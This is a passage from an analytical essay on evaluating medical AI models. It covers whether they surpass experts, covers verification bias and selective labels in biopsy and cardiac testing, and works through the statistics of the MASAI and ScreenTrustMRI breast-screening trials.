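The radiologists' grade explained 9% of the gap in reported pain between Black and white patients, and the model's score explained 43%, according to Allegretto (2023), in *SIIM*, an account of a talk by Ziad Obermeyer, a co-author of the study. To illustrate with an invented gap, if Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points between Black and white patients with the same grade and 5.7 points between those with the same model score. The radiologists' grade also explained little of the gaps by income (16%) and education (8%).

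Pierson and colleagues infer that some of the extra pain comes from damage inside the knee that the standard grade misses. Leskovec says more strongly, "The pain is in the knee." If doctors rely on the grade to decide whom to treat, they may undertreat patients with this kind of damage. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out the study because the researchers built their algorithm to remedy a disparity, whereas a lot of earlier work had looked for disparities that algorithms cause.

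A label based on reported pain also reflects causes outside the knee. *Psychosocial and demographic factors influencing pain scores of patients with knee osteoarthritis* found that such factors significantly affect the pain patients report. For example, uninsured patients had higher scores, which the paper links to low income and perhaps to a feeling of helplessness.

The study's answer is that the model's score summarises only what is visible in the X-ray. Stress is not visible there, so the model can't use it directly to tell which of two patients is in more pain. If the whole racial gap came from outside the knee, and the X-ray contained no clue to a patient's race or circumstances, comparing patients with equal scores should not have reduced the gap to little more than half its original size.

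The second condition is the weaker one, because an X-ray may contain clues to a patient's race, such as body size, bone shape or the clinic's equipment. A model that guessed race from these clues could predict more pain for Black patients and appear to explain the gap without detecting any damage. One way to test for this is to compare patients of the same race, because a score that tracked only race would not show which of two Black patients was in more pain. Stanford HAI says the team analysed Black patients and low-income patients separately to test its hypotheses. Training on diverse patients gave the most accurate predictions of pain and reduced the disparities.

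The model left 57% of the racial gap unexplained. Some of that may come from damage that an X-ray can't show, and some from stress or poverty. The study's conclusion requires only that part of the gap comes from the knee.

### Prostate biopsies labelled by the course of the disease

Most models that read prostate biopsies, like the one for skin biopsies, learn from pathologists' own judgement of the slides. For prostate biopsies, that judgement is the Gleason score. Pathologists grade each of the tumour's growth patterns from 1 to 5 and usually add the numbers for the two most common patterns. *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020) calls the score the most important marker of prognosis that doctors get from the tissue, but acknowledges that pathologists often disagree about it.

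Bulten and colleagues asked 14 pathologists and trainees to grade 160 biopsies, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestions. Three specialists had set the correct grades by consensus. With the suggestions, the group's median agreement with the specialists rose from a kappa of 0.799 to 0.872, but the experiment couldn't show whether the new grades were better at predicting which patients would die of their cancer.

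Labelling each slide with the later course of the disease avoids this problem. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* describes a model that Pinckaers and colleagues developed in 2022 to predict recurrence after surgery. They trained it on 685 cases and tested it on 204. The odds of recurrence roughly tripled with each one-point increase in the model's score, and the score was still a significant predictor after adjustment for other factors. The label was biochemical recurrence, a rise in a blood marker after treatment. It comes before metastasis or death but doesn't always lead to either.

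*Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* used long-term outcomes as labels, including metastasis and death from prostate cancer. The data came from five large randomised trials, with digitised biopsies from 5,654 men and a median follow-up of 11.4 years. Randomised trials suit this purpose because they record outcomes systematically and assign treatments at random, whereas in ordinary care doctors give stronger treatment to the patients who look worst.

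The researchers held back some trial patients for validation and compared the model with the risk groups of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. The model predicted every outcome better, with relative gains of 9.2% to 14.6%. If the risk groups had an AUROC of 0.70, a 10% relative gain would mean an AUROC of 0.77 for the model.

The slides may not account for the whole gain. *Application of digital pathology‐based advanced analytics of tumour microenvironment organisation* reports that the model also receives clinical information, including tumour stage and the Gleason score. Training can give the pathologist's grade as much or as little weight as the outcomes justify, so using it as an input does not create an expert ceiling. But part of the improvement could come from combining familiar clinical facts more efficiently. Risk groups also put many patients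 in the same category and can't rank them within it, which lowers their AUROC. Comparing the full model with one that uses the same clinical facts but no slides would show how much the slides add.

A 2026 review, *Immunological and inflammatory biomarkers of localized and locally advanced prostate cancer*, reports that several models combining slides with other data have outperformed conventional clinical factors. It describes those studies as retrospective, so they can't show whether patients do better when doctors use the predictions.

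### Telling a real gain from an apparent one

Showing that a model surpasses experts requires a label that does not depend on anyone's reading of the input. The ECG, knee and prostate outcome models have such labels, but the Gleason grading system does not. A label from a second test can still lose some of its independence, as happened in Boston, where staff graded mainly the valves they were worried about and left other fields blank.

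A fair comparison also requires experts and the model to do the same task and be scored against the same label. Pierson and colleagues compared how well their model and radiologists' grades predicted patients' pain, but the radiologists had been grading damage on a fixed scale, not trying to predict pain. The result shows that the grade leaves out useful information, but radiologists might be able to see that information if someone taught them what to look for. In the EchoNext comparison, cardiologists did look for structural disease, but without information they would normally have.

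Even a model that beats experts on an independent label may have learned something trivial, such as how to estimate the patient's age. Older people have more heart disease, and Barros, German Mesner and colleagues (2024) note in *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* that networks can infer age and sex from an ECG. A model can therefore use age even when it isn't an input. Age is a legitimate predictor, but the doctor already knows it, so a model that only estimates age adds nothing.

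Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with a simpler predictor. *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms* reports this comparison for deaths, with a predictor that used only age and sex. The published rates of disease in three age bands (under 65, 65 to 79, and 80 or over) allow a similar calculation for the Boston patients. A predictor that used only the age band would have an AUROC of about 0.66.

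| Prediction | Simple predictor | Its AUROC | AUROC of the ECG model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease, Boston | Age band | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Low ejection fraction, Stanford | Five ECG measurements | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Death within 30 days | Age and sex | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Death within five years | Age and sex | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The ECG greatly improves predictions of death within 30 days, when the immediate state of the heart matters most. For death within five years, a network given only the ECG reaches an AUROC of 0.80, barely better than a prediction from age and sex. Combining the ECG with age and sex raises the AUROC to 0.83, so the ECG does contribute something.

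Testing within age groups is another check, and the British study of Mirai did this for breast cancer risk. EchoNext-Mini's AUROC in Boston was 0.773 for patients under 65, 0.751 for those aged 65 to 79 and 0.732 for those aged 80 or over. All three are below the overall 0.790, as expected if age contributes to the overall figure, but far above 0.5. Developers can also match patients with and without disease by age and sex before training, so that neither age nor sex predicts the label. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes* compared several training strategies for detecting a low ejection fraction, and matching gave the best result, an AUROC of 0.947.

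Testing an ECG model at another site can show whether it depends on the make of machine, as the mammography models do. Hughes and colleagues trained their network on ECGs from Philips machines at Stanford, then tested it on recordings from General Electric machines. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.88 at Columbia and to 0.74 among volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. These figures slightly overstate the network's performance, because the researchers tried eight ways of preparing the signals at each site and reported the best result.

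Simpler models based on standard ECG measurements did about as well at the new sites as at Stanford, even though the volunteers were much healthier than hospital patients and their labels came from MRI instead of ultrasound. Hughes and colleagues therefore suspect that the network's performance dropped because of subtle differences in how the two manufacturers process the signal, although they could not find any by inspecting the traces. Much of the network's lead over a five-measurement formula at Stanford may thus have depended on using the same make of machine.

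## Patients who never get the confirming test

Staff at the Boston hospital graded mainly the heart valves that worried them, and doctors choose whom to biopsy in much the same way. A biopsy result exists only if a clinician was suspicious enough to order one, so expert judgment determines which cases have a result, though not what the result is. If every dermatologist thinks one kind of melanoma looks harmless, nobody biopsies it, and the dataset either omits those melanomas or labels them benign.

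Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when the first assessment influences who gets the confirmatory test. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. In computer science, *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes a more general version, in which labels exist only for cases on which a past decision-maker chose to act. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists lending, hiring, child welfare and wildlife conservation as fields with the same problem.

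### Scaling up from the biopsied lesions

Suppose a doctor or a model looks at 10,000 skin lesions and flags 1,000 as suspicious. Doctors biopsy most of the flagged lesions and very few of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Biopsied | 900 | 180 |
| Melanomas among the biopsied | 180 | 4 |
| Estimated melanomas among all | 200 | 200 |

In a study of the biopsied lesions alone, the reader flagged 180 of the 184 melanomas, so the sensitivity appears to be 98%. The reader cleared only 176 of the 896 benign lesions, so the specificity appears to be 20%.

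Begg and Greenes's method, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes it, takes the share of disease among the biopsied lesions in each group and applies it to the whole group. With N₊ and N₋ for the numbers of flagged and unflagged lesions, and p₊ and p₋ for the share of melanomas among the biopsied lesions in each group:

sensitivity = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

specificity = N₋(1 − p₋) / (N₋(1 − p₋) + N₊(1 − p₊))

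Here p₊ is 180/900, or 20%, which gives 200 melanomas among the 1,000 flagged lesions. p₋ is 4/180, or 2.2%, which gives another 200 among the 9,000 unflagged lesions. The corrected sensitivity is 200/400, or 50%, and the corrected specificity is 8,800/9,600, or 92%. After the correction, the reader appears to flag few harmless lesions but miss half of the melanomas.

The corrected sensitivity is also very imprecise, because each of the four melanomas in the unflagged group stands for 50. One more positive biopsy in that group would lower the estimate from 50% to 44%. A 95% confidence interval for p₋ alone gives a sensitivity between about 28% and 78%.

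### When a biopsy depends on more than the flag

The method assumes that, within each group, whether a lesion gets a biopsy does not depend on whether it is a melanoma. That would hold if doctors picked the 180 unflagged lesions to biopsy at random. In practice, a doctor may biopsy an unflagged mole because the patient says it has grown, and growing moles are more often cancerous. The 180 would then include a higher proportion of melanomas than the 8,820 that nobody biopsied. If only 0.2% of those 8,820 were melanomas, the reader would have missed about 22 instead of 200, and the true sensitivity would be 90%.

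The assumption is especially doubtful when researchers run a new AI model on old images. Begg and Greenes had in mind a test whose result helps decide who gets the confirmatory test. The doctors in an old dataset never saw the model's output and ordered biopsies based on their own suspicions. Among the lesions the model clears, the biopsied ones are those that worried a doctor, so scaling up from them will probably overstate the number of cancers the model missed. Researchers can reduce the error by applying the correction separately for each level of suspicion the doctor recorded, but doctors don't write down everything that influences them.

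### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have a blocked coronary artery. They can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube to the heart to look for a blockage, and can open one with a stent. Patients they send home without either test have no label.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on patients whom doctors had tested, to predict from hospital records whether testing would lead to a stent or bypass surgery. They compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about other patients. Doctors had tested many people whom the model placed at low risk, and those tests seldom found anything to treat. The labels for this over-testing finding are complete because all of these patients were tested.

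Under-testing is harder to show, because nobody knows what a test would have found in the untested patients whom the model also rated as high-risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer first looked at what happened to these patients later. Enough of them had serious heart problems or died to suggest that doctors should have tested more of them.

A doctor might still have had a good reason not to test, such as a sign of another illness that wasn't recorded. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared shifts, because some emergency teams test more readily than others and patients don't choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during a shift that tested more, while the average patient gained little. This comparison doesn't require a label for any untested patient. It also shows how a hospital could both waste tests and miss patients who need them. A financial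 incentive to test could explain the wasted tests but not the missed patients, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute the pattern to errors of judgment, including giving too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, an earlier paper, had similar findings on scans for blood clots in the lungs. It examined patients whom a doctor was almost indifferent about testing and concluded that doctors systematically fail to direct scans to the patients at greatest risk.

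Economists disagree about how much such comparisons can establish. They often assume that a doctor who tests more would test everyone a stricter colleague would, plus some others. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, show why this assumption can fail. In their model of pneumonia diagnoses, less skilled radiologists choose a lower threshold because they regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions, and they warn that ignoring these differences can make the results of such designs highly misleading. If the same were true of emergency departments, shifts with more testing would have less skilled doctors, and the comparison could understate the benefit of a well-chosen test. It could overstate the benefit if patients on those shifts also received better care in other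 ways.

Another dispute is over what counts as an error. A doctor who leaves a high-risk patient untested may have judged the risk correctly but put more weight on the dangers of the procedure. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out conditions under which data on past decisions can reveal systematic prediction mistakes. Without such conditions, an unusual preference and a bad prediction can look the same in the data. Later events are useful for labelling either way, because they give some information about patients whom doctors decided not to test.

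### Models that rank untested patients backwards

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model learned only from tested patients, yet its high scores still identified untested patients who later came to harm. This doesn't always happen. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) fine-tuned three networks, pretrained on large ECG collections, to predict stents and bypass surgery, using only patients who had undergone catheterisation. Among such patients, the models' AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted major cardiac events and deaths within 30 days of 65,854 emergency visits without a stress test or catheterisation. The AUROCs fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than guessing, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

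An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 100 have a heart condition that the ECG doesn't show. Symptoms and blood results lead doctors to test 90 of those 100 but only 45 of the other 900. Of another 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, 400 have a heart condition. Doctors test 90% of those 400 and 90% of the other 600.

| ECG | Disease among all | Disease among the tested | Disease among the untested |
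|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 67% | 1% |
| Abnormal | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A model given only the ECG and trained only on tested patients will correctly learn that a normal ECG means higher risk in that group. Applied to untested patients, it will rank the safest people as the highest risk. A larger dataset of tested patients wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the pattern in that group perfectly.

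Weighting, the standard remedy for unrepresentative data, doesn't help either if the weights depend only on the ECG. All the tested patients with a normal ECG would receive the same weight, and 67% of them would still have disease. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, these weights didn't prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true chances of being tested, which took into account the information missing from the model's inputs, restored a useful ranking, but hospitals rarely know those chances.

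In the simulation, neither selective testing alone nor disease that the input couldn't show alone reversed the ranking. With both present and testing at its most selective, the model fell below chance once disease the input couldn't show made up roughly 35% to 40% of all cases.

Schubert and colleagues then varied the label by training a separate model for each diagnosis, using ECGs from 17,016 patients in Chongqing whose coronary arteries had all been imaged. They evaluated these models on the same untested emergency patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which often changes the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.71. The model for unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but a blood test detects no damage, had an AUROC of 0.31. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored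 highest. A model trained on all these diagnoses together had an AUROC of 0.52, because many patients at risk were among those it scored highest and many were among those it scored lowest.

The mechanism is plausible, but these results don't show how much of the reversal it explains. The outcome for tested patients was having an artery reopened, while for untested patients it was having a cardiac event or dying. Cardiologists may avoid operating on frail people, whose ECGs are often abnormal and who often die of other causes. A model that predicts who gets a stent could then give lower scores to the patients more likely to die, even if testing had created no false association. The results for different diagnoses also don't fully fit the theory. Some smaller heart attacks leave the ECG normal too, yet the model trained on that type of attack had an AUROC of 0.68.

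Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing labels that can be detected from the input, or giving the model more of the information that doctors had. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model may have held up better because it used much more of the medical record than an ECG. The same concern applies to mammograms. Some invasive lobular cancers barely show on them, and doctors find those tumours through other scans or symptoms. A training set with every biopsy-confirmed cancer would include normal-looking mammograms from women whose doctors suspected cancer for other reasons.

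### Filling the gap

Random verification deals with the problem most directly. Researchers give the confirmatory test to randomly chosen patients, regardless of how healthy they look. In the skin example, they could biopsy 500 of the 8,820 unflagged lesions that doctors had left alone. They would expect to find 11 melanomas if the rate there were 2.2% and one if it were 0.2%, a large enough difference to tell a sensitivity of 50% from one of 90%. Researchers can also test some groups at higher rates than others and weight the results to compensate. If they tested a fifth of the moderately suspicious lesions and a fiftieth of the rest, they would count each result from the first group five times and each from the second fifty times.

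Whether it is ethical to test patients at random depends on the test. At least 489 of those 500 people would have a small operation and a scar for a benign mole, although the study might save the lives of the 11 with melanoma. Few ethics committees would allow random catheterisation, because it can cause bleeding or a stroke in people who didn't need it. A blood test or an ultrasound scan is much easier to justify. Patients must also agree to take part, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

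Random verification becomes more important once a hospital starts to use a model, because the model's advice can then remove the labels needed to check it. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) examines models that predict laboratory test results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests, which leaves no result to compare with the prediction. The paper's solution is to add some randomness to the alerts and weight the results by the known probabilities. If the software withheld its advice to skip the test in 5% of cases, for example, each of those results would count 20 times. In simulations, this recovered the model's true performance, and the method does not depend on researchers having recorded every reason for a doctor's decision. It adds little burden for patients, since most of them have a test they would have had anyway.

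Research studies sometimes also provide labels that don't depend on a doctor suspecting disease, without choosing at random who gets tested. For example, Hughes and colleagues used heart scans from UK Biobank volunteers, who had an MRI because they had joined the study. Such scans are expensive, and volunteers are healthier than hospital patients.

Following untested patients is less intrusive. It takes staff time and months or years of waiting, and it finds only disease that comes to light before follow-up ends. Including these patients can still change the results considerably. Shen and colleagues' ultrasound system had an AUROC of 0.976 on the full test set, but 0.940 among examinations with a recommended biopsy. Researchers also have an ethical obligation during follow-up. If they run a model on current patients and it gives an untested person a very high score, they have to decide whether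 to tell the doctor. Telling the doctor could save the patient but would spoil the comparison.

Linking hospital files to an existing disease registry costs little per patient, but the registry contains only diseases that a doctor has diagnosed. The main ethical question is whether researchers may use people's records without asking each of them. In *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues reviewed 13 independent tests of mammography AI published up to December 2020. Only two had linked their data to a regional cancer registry, and nine raised concerns about bias or applicability because of their reference standard.

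Researchers who can't collect more labels can at least report bounds, the lowest and highest values that the missing results allow. This costs nothing and exposes no patient to a test. In the skin example, the answer depends heavily on what one is willing to assume:

| Assumption about lesions without a biopsy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 99% |
| No more likely to be melanoma than biopsied lesions in the same group | 47% to 98% |
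| As likely to be melanoma as biopsied lesions in the same group | 50% |
| As above if flagged, but a melanoma rate of 0.2% if unflagged | 90% |

The first range is too wide to be useful. The second makes the modest assumption that doctors tend to biopsy the more dangerous lesions in each group, and it rules out a sensitivity below 47%. Bounds are tighter when fewer labels are missing. In the silent test of EchoNext, 55% of the flagged patients later had an echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed disease. So between about 41% and 86% of all flagged patients had disease, depending on how many of the 45% without a scan had it. If doctors scanned the sicker patients, the upper limit falls to about 74%.

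Lakkaraju and colleagues propose another method that needs no new tests, called contraction. Applied to skin lesions, it would start with the doctor who biopsies the largest share of the lesions they see, say 10%, and use the model to discard the least suspicious of those biopsied until the rest make up 6% of all the lesions that doctor saw. Researchers could then compare the cancers among the remaining lesions with those found by a doctor who biopsies 6%. The comparison is fair if chance decides which patient sees which doctor. The method provides no information about lesions that even the first doctor didn't biopsy.

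Other methods fill in the missing labels with estimates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. If every dermatologist leaves a certain type of spot alone, the method would label those spots benign. This is easy and probably right for most of them, but the model also learns any mistake that all the experts share. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* instead alternates between estimating the missing labels and retraining the model on them. This avoids using experts' decisions as labels, but the estimates are only as good as the method's assumptions about how doctors chose whom to test.

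### Groups with no labels at all

All these methods work best when every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. If one kind of patient is never tested, their weight is one divided by zero, which is undefined, and we can't learn about them through any statistical correction.

People with poor access to care come close to this situation. Suppose 10% of the patients at each of two clinics have a disease, and doctors diagnose 80% of the cases at one clinic but only 40% at the other. If developers treat everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, the recorded rates are 8% and 4%, and a model may learn that patients at the second clinic are half as likely to be ill. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to test would test even fewer of them. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that a recorded diagnosis may be reliable while its absence could mean either no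 disease or a missed case. It describes methods that treat only the positive labels as known and correct for an estimated rate of missed cases. Developers need to estimate this rate separately for each clinic, because a single average would leave the gap between them in place. Offering free tests to a random sample of patients at the second clinic would provide the estimate there, and would benefit people who had too little testing before.

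Some patients lack a label even though they have good access to care. Discover's *How bias can creep into health care algorithms and data* describes silent heart attacks, which may cause nothing more than tiredness. They raise the risk of stroke and of death over the next ten years, but they enter a patient's records only if a doctor diagnoses them. Registry linkage would not find undiagnosed cases, but a study that gave everyone a heart scan would.

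Rare diseases provide too few positive labels, and verifying patients at random is impractical. If one person in 50,000 has a disease, random testing would find an average of one case per 50,000 people tested. A health system with 500,000 patients would have about ten cases, and fewer would be diagnosed because doctors have to consider a rare disease before they test for it. Even if a model detected nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. Hospitals can pool their cases, but the pool will still over-represent patients with textbook symptoms, whom doctors diagnose most easily.

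Other conditions have no definitive test. Doctors diagnose migraine and most psychiatric disorders from what patients say and how they behave, so examining more patients would only produce more expert labels. Developers can sometimes train a model to predict something else that matters and can be observed, as Pierson and colleagues did with knee pain. For instance, a model could predict how many days of headache a patient will report next month, or whether a depressed patient will be back at work in a year. It could outperform doctors at that prediction, but nobody could show that it recognised migraine or depression better than they did.

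## How long outcomes take, and what trials with follow-up found

A biopsy can label a photograph of a mole within days, but labeling a clear mammogram takes two or three years of follow-up. Finding out whether a model helps patients, not just whether it is accurate, takes at least as long.

### Three sources of delay

Where women are screened every two years, an interval cancer may appear at any time before the next appointment, so each woman needs two years of follow-up. Researchers also need enough interval cancers to compare. In Sweden, fewer than two women in 1,000 have one after a screening round, so a study of 10,000 women would record fewer than 20. Researchers then need time to analyse and publish the results, and hospitals need time to act on them.

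Two Swedish trials show how these delays add up. MASAI, a trial of AI-supported mammogram reading led by Lund University, enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. All participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *The Lancet* published the main result in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. ScreenTrustMRI, which offered MRI scans to women whom an AI tool rated as high-risk, also started in April 2021. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives August 2025 as the expected end of follow-up. The main result appeared in November 2026.

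AI models change faster than trials can follow patients. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2026 that models lead its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, about 15 models would take the lead during two years of follow-up. The index covers general-purpose models, and companies update mammography software less often, partly because regulators have to clear it. Still, by the time a trial reports, hospitals may no longer be able to buy the version it tested.

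The wait for outcomes matters less when researchers want to measure a new model's accuracy, because they can test it on stored mammograms whose outcomes they already know, as Kelly and colleagues did with a newer version of Google's model. They have to wait only once for each collection of images, however many models they test on it. A screening programme that keeps following its patients gains another year of labelled mammograms every year. The newest of these are always two or three years old, so thresholds set on them may not suit current equipment.

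A trial is needed to find out what happens to patients when doctors act on a model's output, and a new model may require a new trial. If an updated version flags different women, the old trial can't show whether those women benefit.

### What MASAI found

The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Using the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

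The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning not much worse than standard reading. The researchers had decided in advance that they needed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard group's. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results, and Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives some of the underlying counts:

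| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test. But the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Telegraph India nevertheless reports that AI-supported mammography reduced these cancers by 12%, and Lund University used the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases".

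The interval cancers in the AI-supported group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 vs. 89), larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 vs. 48), or of a more aggressive subtype (43 vs. 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and none of the three differences would be statistically significant in a simple test.

Non-inferiority is still valuable because a programme short of radiologists could save much of their reading time without a large increase in missed cancers. However, the evidence comes from favourable conditions. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced.

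### The size of trial needed to prove a reduction

A standard formula gives the number of women, n, that each group would need for a trial to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With MASAI's rates of 0.00155 and 0.00176, the trial would need about 590,000 women per group, 11 times as many as MASAI had. At MASAI's enrollment pace, recruitment alone would take about 18 years.

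If AI-supported reading truly reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial of MASAI's size would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the reduction. For the trial to have an 80% chance, the true reduction would have to be about 37%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect on interval cancers.

Small improvements to a model are hard to test because the formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many women. An updated model that was slightly better than its predecessor could be obsolete long before enough interval cancers had been recorded to show the improvement.

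### More cancers found, but few interval cancers prevented

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but their patients had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap, since the confidence interval extends to 33 fewer. But 33 is less than half of 76, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years.

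Some of them may be cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screen. In Kelly and colleagues' British data, cancers found at the next screen outnumbered interval cancers. AI may also detect some cancers much earlier. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* quotes the Karolinska radiologist Fredrik Strand as saying that about 20% of breast cancers show signs visible to AI around six years before diagnosis.

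Overdiagnosis could also explain the extra cancers, but two findings suggest that it is not the main explanation. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small, invasive and confined to the breast. AI support also raised sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which are more often suspected of being harmless. Neither finding rules out overdiagnosis, because a small invasive cancer can grow so slowly that the woman dies of something else first.

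Later screening rounds could help distinguish between the two explanations. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, radiologists would eventually find the corresponding cancers in the standard group, and the totals would even out. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, the AI-supported group's total would stay higher. But this comparison works only while the standard group continues without AI. Once those women also have AI-supported screening, radiologists will find harmless cancers among them too, and the totals will even out under either explanation. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

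Overdiagnosis can also inflate the trial's measure of sensitivity, which was significantly higher with AI support (p = 0.031). Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity by dividing screen-detected cancers by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If radiologists had found 76 more harmless cancers in the standard group, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% with no fewer interval cancers. Overdiagnosis could therefore account for about two-thirds of the observed increase.

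### MRI for women whom AI selects

ScreenTrustMRI tested a different use of AI, choosing women for an extra scan after a normal mammogram. The tool, AISmartDensity, combines predictions of how likely the breast tissue is to hide a tumour, how high the woman's underlying risk is, and whether the image contains signs of cancer. The three predictions have equal weight, according to the trial's protocol, *Image analysis with artificial intelligence to increase precision in breast cancer screening*.

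*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that an AI tool scored the normal mammograms of 59,810 women at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm and rated 4,555 of the women (7.6%) as high-risk. Of the high-risk women, 1,315 took part in a trial. The researchers offered an MRI scan to about half of the participants, chosen at random, and the others continued with ordinary screening. The main outcome was early detection failure within 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

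*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports an early detection failure rate of 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. With roughly 660 women in each group, that is about three women compared with 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval based on these counts runs from a 40% to a 95% reduction.

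About 520 women per group would be enough to detect a difference of this size, by the formula used for MASAI. The number is so much smaller partly because MRI had a large effect and partly because early detection failures were common among the women the tool had selected. Researchers can therefore shorten the wait for outcomes by using a predictive model to enrol the patients most likely to have them.

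In ScreenTrustMRI, researchers used AI to select both groups of women, and the groups differed only in whether the women were offered MRI. The result therefore measures the benefit of MRI for women whom this tool selects, not whether AI selects women better than another method. MRI might also have helped women chosen for a family history of cancer. To test the selection itself, researchers could randomly assign women to be selected by AI or by another method, offer the same number of scans under each, and count the failures among all the women, scanned or not.

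Some indirect evidence does favour the tool. Among women it rated as low-risk, who were not part of the randomised comparison, Gudmundsson reports just under 3 failures per 1,000, so even a perfect scan could have prevented no more than that. Among high-risk women, MRI prevented about 21 per 1,000.

Salim and colleagues also compare their results with those of DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations in Stockholm and 16.5 in the Netherlands. Selection may not explain all of this difference, because the trials took place in different countries and DENSE enrolled no women under 50.

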